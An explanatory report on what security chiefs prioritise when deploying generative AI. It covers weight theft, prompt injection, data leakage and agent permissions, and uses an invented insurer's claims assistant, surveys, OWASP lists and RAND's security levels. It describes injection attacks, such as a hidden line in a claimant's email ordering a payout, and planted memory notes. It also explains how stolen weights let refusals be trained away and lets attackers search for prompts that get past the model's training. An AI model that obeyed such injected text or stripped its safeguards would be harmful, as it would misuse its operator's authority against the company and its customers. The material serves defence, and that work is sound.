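# Chief information security officers' priorities for generative AI: model weights, prompt injection, data exfiltration and authority

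## What does a security chief have to protect when a company deploys a language model?

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's information and systems. Since 2023 those systems have increasingly included generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Much of it runs on language models, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Security leaders who deploy language models commonly name three technical concerns: theft of the model, hidden instructions that take it over, and leaks of company data. Companies have begun to let models take actions as well as write, which raises questions of authority: what the system may do, who can permit it, and who answers for the result.

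### What a CISO does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards that federal agencies follow and many companies also use. Tenable's *Senior Information Security Officer* reprints an older NIST text under which an organisation appoints one official to "coordinate, develop, implement, and maintain" an organisation-wide security programme. The official's title varies. In the winter of 2025–26, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenues of a billion dollars or more, and 49% of those organisations had a chief information security officer (CISO), up from 31% in 2023. Much of the risk a CISO has to manage comes from other people's decisions. For example, if the head of claims at an insurer decides to automate small payouts, the CISO has to make that safe or explain to the board why it isn't.

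NIST's glossary entry *information security*, which follows US law, gives the settled definition of the term: protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, to maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping to the agreed restrictions on who may see information, which an insurer breaches if it sends one customer's medical report to another. Integrity means guarding against improper changes, such as a fraudster altering the bank details on a claim. Availability means that people can access and use information when they need it, which they can't do if the claims system is down the morning after a storm.

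These aims carry over to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, guidelines still in preparation, applies all three to language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. (The title dates from October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) A CISO's work on AI also includes using it for defence and thwarting attackers who use it, both of which the preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers. But stolen models, hidden instructions, lost data and disputed authority are all part of securing the AI systems that a company itself deploys.

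### The claims assistant and its parts

Consider an invented insurer whose claims department uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can

- read claimants' emails and the claim files, which hold photographs, repair quotes, medical reports and bank details;
- write to claimants by email;
- approve payments of up to 500 pounds, while a human claims handler decides anything larger.

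This makes it an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as write text. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as making decisions and acting "with limited human supervision".

Suppose a claimant writes that a burst pipe has ruined a carpet and asks for 320 pounds. Many components have to work together before the claimant is paid, and the CISO has to think about each of them.

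The central asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that a trained model uses, layer by layer, to turn input text into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of the initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so stealing a copy saves the thief a great deal of money.

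This insurer's rules come from the system prompt, not the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions to handle household claims, stay polite and never discuss another customer. The insurer writes these instructions, and the software places them ahead of every conversation. The system prompt, the claimant's email and everything else the model works from must fit into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The software also looks up documents as the request requires, such as the policy wording and the claim file, and adds them to the context window, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

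Another part may come from memory, the notes that a system keeps from one conversation to the next. In *AI Defense Matrix*, a framework for identifying what a company has to defend in an AI system, Zeltser and Yu point out that an attack on memory can outlast the model. If someone plants a false note that a certain claimant needs no receipts, the note is still there after the insurer switches to a different model.

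Tools are functions that the model can call, such as opening a claim file, approving a payment or sending an email. In Rescorla's description, software called the agent wrapper sends the model the user's request, with a list of the available tools and a description of each. To use a tool, the model replies in a special structured format that names it. The wrapper detects this, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, without notifying the user. The exchange repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. For the ruined carpet, the assistant might open the policy, then the claim file, then use the payment tool and finally the email tool.

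The model only produces text, and other software moves the money. A payment system that enforces the 500-pound limit will therefore reject a request for 5,000 pounds whatever the model writes, while a limit stated only in the system prompt holds only as long as the model follows it.

These tools all need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that open the mailbox, the claims database and the payment system. An agent identity is the account and credentials an agent uses to reach other systems. Zeltser and Yu put agent identities in their own category because agents generate many credentials and pass tasks to other agents and tools, which conventional identity systems do not handle well. The old security rule of least privilege still applies here, and it means that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. An assistant for household claims, for example, should not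 have access to the motor files.

The security chief also has to protect the logs, which record what went into the model, what came out and which tools ran. Without them, the insurer cannot reconstruct why the assistant paid for a carpet. The logs also contain another copy of every medical report and bank detail that passed through the context window, so they need as much protection as the claim files.

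### Three kinds of deployment

Where these parts sit, and so who has to guard them, depends on how the company gets its model.

A company can use a language model through a provider's service. The provider keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own machines, and customers use it through a chat window or a programming interface (API). According to Rescorla, all of the most capable models were closed in this way in July 2026. A customer has no weights to protect, but it has to send its data to the provider and trust the provider not to misuse that data.

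A company can instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on machines it controls, and its data can then stay on those machines. Nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, but the company still has reason to care whether its copy is genuine and who made it. Rescorla warns that a local model may behave maliciously if an untrusted third party trained it.

A company can also make its own model, either by training one from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is comparatively cheap. An insurer could fine-tune a model on ten years of settled claims, and the resulting weights would be a company secret that might also contain traces of those claims.

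| Deployment | Who holds the weights | Who holds the data | Who holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached through a provider's service | The provider | The company, and the provider for whatever the company sends | The company, and the provider if it runs the tools |
| Open-weight model run in-house | The company and anyone else who downloads them | The company | The company |
| Model the company trained or fine-tuned | The company, or a provider if the company tunes the model on a provider's service | The company, including the training data; also the provider if it hosts the model | The company, and the provider if it runs the tools |

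Zeltser and Yu assign weight protection to companies that host their own models. Companies that use a model as a service have to evaluate the provider, review the model card (the developer's description of the model) and pin the version so that an update does not change the assistant's behaviour without warning.

A company has to protect the credentials it gives a language model, however it deploys the model. It can avoid guarding secret weights by renting a model or downloading a public one, and it can keep its data away from a provider by running the model in-house. But an insurer's assistant that pays claims always needs access to the payment system, and someone at the insurer has to grant it.

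The invented insurer rents: it reaches its model through a provider's service and runs the wrapper, the tools and the claim files itself.

### Where the concerns fall on the assistant

A thief would steal the weights from the provider's servers, and the insurer would lose little unless it had fine-tuned the model on its own claims.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a model contains instructions that the model follows against the wishes of its user or operator. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in material the model reads while working, such as an email, web page or document. For the claims assistant, the obvious route is a claimant's email containing a line, perhaps in white type on a white background, that tells the assistant to approve the full 500 pounds.

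Data leakage is company data reaching someone who should not have it, by any route, including accident. Data exfiltration is leakage that an attacker causes on purpose. If the assistant emailed one claimant's medical report to another claimant, that would be leakage even if it happened by mistake, and it would also be exfiltration if an attacker had arranged it.

Authority covers what an agent may do, on whose behalf, and who gave it permission. Autonomy is how far the agent may use that authority without a person approving each action. At the insurer, someone must decide that the assistant may pay out 500 pounds without a person's approval, and someone must be accountable if it pays a claim it should have refused.

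These concerns overlap in what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. For example, a claimant who isn't allowed to approve payments could send an email that takes over the assistant and use its authority to approve one, without needing a password.

### From chatbot bans to agents

Security chiefs first met these problems in a simpler form, when staff pasted information into a chat window. In the spring of 2023 Samsung Electronics found three cases in which engineers in its semiconductor division had put company material into ChatGPT, as Jo reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (2023). One employee had uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes, according to Gordon's *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data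 to A.I. chatbots* (2023). From 1 May Samsung temporarily banned generative AI tools on company computers in its consumer-device division and threatened offenders with dismissal. Amazon had already warned its staff in January against uploading confidential information, JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly barred ChatGPT, and Apple restricted ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, as Fortune (2023) reported that May.

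The fear was that a chatbot would absorb a secret and repeat it to a stranger. OpenAI did say that it could train its models on what users typed, but Jo found it unclear whether any of Samsung's material had reached another user. A documented exposure from the same months did not involve the model. On 20 March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI found that it might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI's server fetched user data from a cache over shared connections. If a request was cancelled before the server collected the reply, the reply could stay in the connection, and a later request for a different user could pick it up. A change OpenAI had made to its server that morning caused a spike in such cancellations. Any online service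 can have this kind of fault, so a company that sends its data to a provider is also exposed to the provider's ordinary bugs.

On 18 April 2023 the venture group Team8 published *A CISOs Guide* (Evron, 2023), written with its "CISO Village". It listed the questions that security chiefs were asking, starting with who in the organisation was using the technology, and for what. Much of that use was shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval. The guide rated the exposure of sensitive data a "high" risk. It also explained, as Insurance Journal (2023) recounted, that one user's input could not surface in another's answer, as was popularly feared, because models of the time could not update themselves in real time, though this might not hold for later versions trained on that input. The guide concluded that companies could manage the risks. That conclusion suited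 some of the people behind it, since Team8 builds and funds technology companies, including cybersecurity firms, and an executive of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, helped with the drafting. Team8's *New Report Supported by Hundreds of Security Leaders Uncovers Enterprise Risks* counts the whole CISO Village as co-author, while the contributors named in the guide included dozens of CISOs.

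The guide warned that an attacker who compromised an outside application built on a language model could use it to reach the user's email and browser and take actions on the user's behalf. That warning has become more relevant since April 2023, when few companies had such applications to attack. By June 2026 Samsung had reversed its policy. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reported that the consumer-device division would officially allow all three services. A wider agreement followed ten days later. According to *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (OpenAI, 2026), it gave every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, and the consumer-device division worldwide, both ChatGPT and Codex, a tool that writes and debugs software and builds automated workflows. Rescorla notes that comparable products such as Claude Code can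 read and edit files on the user's own machine, so users don't have to paste anything in. In Deloitte's account, CISOs used to ask who can reach which system, and now they also ask what can reach it, when and on whose behalf.

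## Which AI risks do security leaders rank highest?

Security leaders most often name the loss of company data when asked what worries them about AI. People who build and test software based on language models rank prompt injection first. Both groups rank agents' permissions and credentials high and barely mention theft of model weights.

### Surveys of security leaders and their staff

The largest survey, which covers only CISOs, is by Proofpoint, a company that sells email security and data-loss prevention. It questioned 1,600 CISOs in 16 countries in 2025 and again in 2026. Underhill's *AI and Human Risk Reshape CISO Priorities in 2026* (2026) reports that 78% considered generative AI a security risk in the later edition, up from 60%, and 77% were concerned about losing customer data through public AI tools. According to BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns*,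 80% of American CISOs had that concern in 2025, but because that figure covers only one country, it doesn't show that the worry has eased.

CISOs became more worried about AI in a year when they became less worried about security in general. The share expecting a material cyberattack within twelve months fell from 76% to 61%. When Proofpoint asked them to choose among threats, they selected cloud account takeover most often, at 33%. Asked which technologies might introduce risk, they put collaboration platforms first, with AI assistants and agents close behind. Most still want the technology, with 85% calling the safe use of AI assistants and copilots a top priority for the next two years, but 78% of companies block or restrict staff's use of generative AI.

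The World Economic Forum surveyed business leaders, a broader group, for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. Their most common fear about AI was data leaks, followed closely by advances in attackers' abilities, according to Briefly's *Businesses are finally asking whether their AI is secure*. A company can reduce leaks by changing how it uses AI, but it faces better-equipped attackers even if it doesn't use AI. The share of leaders who said they assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year.

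O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher and training company, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was among the main concerns of 49%, as Markovic reported in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). The same share worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output. About a quarter named phishing emails written by AI, and only 11% named prompt injection. Markovic notes that Loukides, who wrote up the results for O'Reilly in *The State of AI Security* (2026), thought 11% was low and pointed to research in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text meant to fool AI software. At that rate, a large employer would receive many such résumés, but the figure doesn't show how often the hidden text works.

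O'Reilly also asked about agents. The top worry was that they have excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. O'Reilly combined permissions and ownership in one answer, but they are separate problems, and cutting an agent's access solves only the first. The insurer's assistant would have excessive permissions if its account could open motor files as well as household ones. It would lack an owner if the manager who commissioned it had moved on and nobody had taken over.

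In July 2026, Yu and Zeltser began surveying security professionals, basing the survey on the asset types in their AI Defense Matrix. The more than 300 respondents most often named runtime AI data and agent identities as their top worries, according to Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026). Runtime AI data means the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that flow through an agent while it works.

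People could give that answer out of fear of leaks or of prompt injection, because runtime data can leak and can also carry an attacker's instructions. A security chief would give it whether they expected a claimant's email to take over the assistant or expected the assistant to send out medical reports.

The two assets that respondents worried about most were among the least likely to have dedicated controls, as was the orchestration layer, the software that connects a model to its tools. Respondents mostly secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and used products made specifically for AI security least. Responsibility for AI security was unsettled here too. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary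 owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't yet decided.

Budget plans are one way to check the concerns that CISOs report. The consultancy BCG and the expert network GLG surveyed 302 CISOs in March 2026. These CISOs expected budgets to rise for cloud, data and managed security, and expected AI adoption to keep pushing up security spending for another year or two before budgets returned to normal. More money for data security is consistent with the worry about leaks, but companies might spend it on databases unrelated to AI. The money may also fall short of the added work, since 79% of the CISOs Proofpoint surveyed said their organisations expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise.

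### Where theft of model weights appears

Weight theft does not appear in the headline results of any of these surveys. The research firm CyberEdge Group ran a related 27-question survey of IT security professionals in November and December 2025, and respondents rated proprietary language models the hardest to secure of 14 IT components (*Four in Five IT Security Pros*, 2026). That rating may not reflect concern about weight theft, because "hard to secure" could mean hard to protect from thieves or from a hostile email, and "proprietary" could describe a company's own model or one it rents from a provider.

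Weight theft might rank low because companies that rent a model or run a public one have no secret weights to lose. A survey could test this by asking only organisations that have trained or fine-tuned their own models. If they ranked theft high, its low rank in general surveys would reflect how few companies own valuable weights rather than how the owners judge the danger.

### The lists that practitioners use

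Developers and security teams often work from lists by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks in software built on large language models. The first edition came out in 2023. The second, for 2025, carried the date November 2024, and the third followed in August 2026. These are the positions of the risks closest to the CISO's concerns:

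| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Model theft | 10 | Part of unbounded consumption, at 10 | Part of unbounded consumption, at 6 |

OWASP's 2023 list had a separate entry for model theft, *LLM10*. Its examples included an intruder breaking into a company's model storage, a disgruntled employee leaking a model, and an attacker copying a model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

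In the next edition, OWASP moved model theft into a broader entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let people run a model without proper limits. The entry includes copying a model by querying it, because that takes a great many queries, as well as attacks that overload a service or run up its owner's bill. OWASP dropped the intruder and the disgruntled employee from its examples but kept its advice to restrict access to stored models. It also kept one way to steal the weights themselves, through side channels, which are information a system leaks indirectly as it runs.

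The entry climbed from tenth to sixth in 2026 because of financial risk. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP rewrote it around the fact that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost. The entry still covers model extraction, a form of theft, as Eric notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), a commentary on the Taiwanese site iThome. Because OWASP ranks theft together with runaway bills, the entry's position can't show how much practitioners worry about theft alone.

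The 2026 edition also changed how OWASP ranks risks. Practitioners' votes shaped the earlier lists. For this one, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The incident data makes up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and the vote makes up the rest.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents, as Coker reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the danger.

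That may be right, but the incident data can't confirm it, because a low count would also fit a threat that attackers seldom use successfully. Companies also work hard to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, yet the vote and the record match closely for that risk. Some of the difference may come from how incidents are classified. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out a customer's file, the incident could be recorded as either an injection or a disclosure. Public vulnerability databases also mainly collect software flaws, and an insurer that absorbs a fraudulent 500-pound payment has little reason to report one.

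Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software rely on, showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the record, and it ended up seventh. This fits O'Reilly's survey, where unchecked AI output worried as many people as data leaks did. Misinformation can do harm without an attacker, as when a claims assistant misreads a policy and refuses a valid claim.

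The vote and the record agreed on excessive agency, which rose further up the list than anything except unbounded consumption. OWASP traces it to three causes, which the claims assistant can illustrate. Excessive functionality would be a tool for deleting claim files, which the assistant never needs. Excessive permissions would be an account that can pay any amount, with the 500-pound limit written only in the system prompt. Excessive autonomy would be letting the assistant make payments that a claims handler should review first. In *The hardest AI security problems*, Constantin (2026) took the rise to mean that the hardest problems now concern what an agent has permission to do.

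Excessive agency and prompt injection often work together, so it is somewhat odd to rank one against the other. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system in the outer ring, things that make an attack worse in the middle ring, and the resulting harm at the centre. Excessive agency belongs mainly in the middle ring. For example, an instruction in a claimant's email enters the system through prompt injection, and the assistant's permissions then determine how much the insurer loses. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what it can do and what its output can reach.

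In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the older list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the newer one treats it as an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. In *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, written for the security vendor A10 Networks, Utter (2026) similarly assigns the model layer to one list and the execution layer to the other.

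A chatbot that only explained the insurer's policy wording would fall mostly under the older list. The claims assistant needs both lists because it stores memories, sends messages and makes payments. The 2026 entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the agentic list for such cases. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards controls that operate while an agent is running.

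### How far to trust the rankings

Many of the organisations behind these figures sell products or services related to the findings. Proofpoint, which reports that CISOs fear data loss, sells protection against it. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents were concerned about AI agents, and 96% said that defensive AI, which Darktrace sells, significantly improves their security. O'Reilly sells training, and its report on the survey has "skills gaps" in the subtitle. OWASP is a non-profit, but security vendors sponsor its generative AI project, and Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, is an executive at the security vendor Exabeam.

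A company's commercial interest can influence which questions it asks and which results it headlines, even if the answers are true. Agreement between organisations with different interests is therefore stronger evidence than a high percentage from any one of them. The Forum, which does not sell data-loss software, also found that leaks ranked highest.

The surveys also differ in who answered. Proofpoint and BCG surveyed CISOs, while O'Reilly's sample was much broader. The only screening question in O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which appears to be the questionnaire it used, is whether people are involved with cybersecurity as part of their job, so a junior analyst would qualify.

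Answers can vary a good deal with seniority. The security company Heimdal (2026) surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. Among the Americans, 29% of executives and vice-presidents said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. The British figures were 18% and 11%. SANS, a security training institute, found that leaders and practitioners diverged most sharply on governance. These gaps are a good reason not to treat O'Reilly's 11% as the view of CISOs, but they are gaps in confidence, so they don't show whether a CISO would rank prompt injection higher than an analyst would.

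The people who answered O'Reilly's survey, like the volunteers who answered Yu and Zeltser, may not resemble security professionals in general, because people who choose to answer a survey about AI security probably take more interest in it than their colleagues do. Sample size is a smaller concern. If O'Reilly's 209 respondents were a random sample, chance could shift the 49% by about seven points in either direction and the 11% by about four, which would still leave a wide gap between them.

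The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. Someone who says they are "concerned" about agents may be equally concerned about ransomware and passwords. Darktrace's 92% therefore doesn't show whether agents rank above or below other risks, although the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) repeats the figure in a headline. Proofpoint's results also varied with the question format. More than three quarters of CISOs agreed that generative AI was a risk, but when they had to select threats, only a third chose the most common one.

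Respondents can also choose only from the risks a survey lists. This is the main difficulty in ranking weight theft, and it affects authority too. O'Reilly asked about agents separately, so excessive permissions ranked first among problems with agents but were never compared with data leaks. The survey therefore doesn't show which of the two respondents fear more.

How much security leaders worry about a risk is a poor measure of the losses it causes. In O'Reilly's survey, 55% had encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year, making it the most common AI-assisted attack, but only a quarter counted it among their top concerns. Yu and Zeltser found that AI-generated code was the most widespread AI asset, but almost nobody named it as a worry. Proofpoint's figures allow a rough comparison of concern with loss. While 77% of its CISOs were concerned about losing customer data through public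 AI tools, about one in five had a material data loss and cited AI misuse or misconfiguration as a cause (37% of the 53% who reported a loss). Malicious insiders were a more common cause, cited by 46% of the organisations that lost data.

Loukides suspects that phishing causes little worry because it is familiar, with trained staff and filters that catch many of the emails. OWASP also cites good defences, but to explain why a threat that worries practitioners greatly seldom appears in the record. Both explanations could be correct. If they are, strong defences can go with either low or high worry, and a CISO can't judge from the level of worry alone how well defended a company is or how much it stands to lose.

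### What holds up

Data leakage still ranks near the top despite these objections. CISOs, business leaders and a mixed group of security staff all rate it highly, in surveys by a vendor, an international forum and a publisher. OWASP's practitioners rank it second, and the incident record supports that ranking. The percentages come from different questions, so one survey's 77% is not comparable with another's 49%. The surveys also record opinions, so the amount of data that leaks has to be measured separately.

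OWASP and O'Reilly probably disagree less about prompt injection than they appear to. OWASP ranks risks to an application built on a language model. O'Reilly asked about AI risk across a whole organisation, where staff paste documents into chatbots and criminals use AI to write phishing emails. The insurer's CISO could reasonably consider prompt injection the greatest threat to the claims assistant and still worry more about 2,000 employees with access to public chatbots.

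The evidence on authority is more recent and there is less of it, but it consistently suggests that authority is a major concern. O'Reilly's respondents chose permissions and ownership, Yu and Zeltser's chose agent identities, and OWASP moved excessive agency up to third with support from its incident data. This evidence doesn't show that CISOs now rank authority above data leakage. Yu and Zeltser's question came closest to comparing the two directly. It offered both data and identities as answers, and respondents chose those two most often.

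The surveys don't show whether security leaders rank weight theft low or weren't asked about it. A CISO would do better to start by finding out whether the company holds any weights worth stealing.

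## Who has to protect model weights, and how?

Protecting model weights is mostly the job of the companies that train the most capable models and keep the weights secret. A determined government could probably still steal them. A company that fine-tunes a model has much less to protect, though its weights may reveal some of the data it trained on. A customer of a hosted service, like the insurer with the claims assistant, has no weights to protect.

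### What a thief gains from a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of the problem. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Many employees know the architecture, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

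A thief also escapes the provider's safeguards. Providers train their models to refuse some requests, and they monitor hosted models for misuse and close accounts. They can't monitor a stolen copy, and the thief can remove most of its refusals with a little more training.

A stolen copy also helps attackers find prompts that get past the model's training. Someone with only a chat window must guess which wording will work, but someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the answer, and test thousands of prompts without the provider noticing. Prompts that work on the copy will often work on the hosted model too, because it has the same weights. Even the insurer therefore has an indirect interest in its provider's security, because a fraudster could test hostile emails on a stolen copy of the claims assistant's model before sending them.

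The developer can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked permanently, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and perhaps a second, from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

### How the loss differs between companies

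A frontier laboratory (a developer of the most capable models) could lose its commercial lead if its model weights were stolen. Much of the other harm would fall on people outside the company, for example if a hostile state used the model to write cyberattacks. A laboratory that counted only its own losses would therefore probably spend too little on security.

When a company fine-tunes a model, the base model is often public or belongs to someone else, and the valuable part is what the company added. If the insurer had fine-tuned a model on ten years of settled claims, a fraudster could use the stolen weights to learn what kinds of claims get paid. The weights might also be easy to steal, because many companies fine-tune by training an adapter, a small add-on file, and leave the base model unchanged. A 200-megabyte adapter takes 16 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second.

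A customer of a hosted service can still have its account key stolen, which would let the thief use the model at the customer's expense. But the customer can cancel a stolen key, so the damage is easier to stop than if model weights were stolen.

### Attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers can exploit software flaws, use stolen passwords, break the access-control system or find a badly protected copy that someone forgot. They can also attack the software used to run AI, eavesdrop on isolated networks, enter the building, compromise a supplier, or bribe or blackmail an employee.

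Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, they began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out. RAND also pointed to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A laboratory can encrypt its main copy perfectly and still have the model stolen because a researcher left a second copy on an ordinary server.

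The experts also scored how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders, but disagreed more about what the most capable states can do. National security officials told RAND that the vast majority of these states' operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND warned that estimates based on publicly known attacks would be too low.

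From these scores RAND built five security levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of copies, outside security reviews |
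| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, encryption in use, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

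The top two security levels differ in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. SL4 protects against operations that a leading agency could run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 protects against the handful it prioritizes. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The levels are expert estimates, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. Experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

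### What level the laboratories meet

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with security reviews who said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, said that the laboratories could do much more and that governments should require it.

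Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since an outsider could easily miss a control or assume one that doesn't work. But according to Faisal, Anthropic itself said in its August 2026 risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of unknown software flaws were out of scope for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them yet. SL3 is meant to stop insiders too, so there is some doubt about whether Anthropic reaches even that level.

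In 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, as described in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The break-in showed that groups other than states can get into an AI laboratory. Entering a company's network is only one stage of stealing its weights, which is why RAND's higher security levels call for several independent layers of defense.

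Laboratories also have to consider the model itself as a possible insider threat, because a model that writes code on their servers may have some of the access a human engineer has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by its own models.

### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. Copies tend to multiply because researchers use them in experiments, servers use them to answer customers' requests, and some customers run the model on their own premises. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because a laboratory can't control access to a copy it doesn't know about.

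Access rules then limit what people can do with those copies. Most staff who use a model don't need to read the weight file, so a laboratory can give them an interface that accepts a prompt or a training job and returns the result but has no command for exporting the weights. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to use them falls to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. Restricted interfaces ease this disagreement because they let more people work with the model without being able to copy it.

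Requiring approval by two people protects against an employee who has been bribed or threatened. When one engineer asks to move the weights, the system blocks the transfer until another approves it. This works only if the second person checks the request and no single administrator can turn the rule off.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An intruder who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Encryption in use is meant to prevent this. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. To receive the key, the processor must first send signed proof that it is running approved software. A flaw in that software could still leak the weights, and attackers may learn something from side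 channels such as timing or power use.

In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it wasn't yet ready for production. It was still a priority two years later, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas for work by importance for *AI Security Priorities*. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, permissions for AI agents third, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services or agent monitoring, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand those markets.

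#### Limits on outgoing traffic

Stealing a large model over a network takes time, and a laboratory can lengthen that time by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits.

- At 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
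- At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times. A thief who can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter halves them but gets a somewhat less capable model.

The faster transfer might be finished in a weekend. With the slower one, a security team has three months to notice a steady flow of data to an unfamiliar address. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit set in software.

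The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought it ineffective and damaging to legitimate use. Rough arithmetic shows why the question is hard to settle. If a busy service sends out 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its output is 3.2 megabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could carry out the whole model in 29 days. A laboratory can't set the limit below what its customers need, so a large service needs a fairly high one. It can reduce how much a thief could take by spreading the traffic across many machines, each with its own low limit, and by checking that what leaves is really text.

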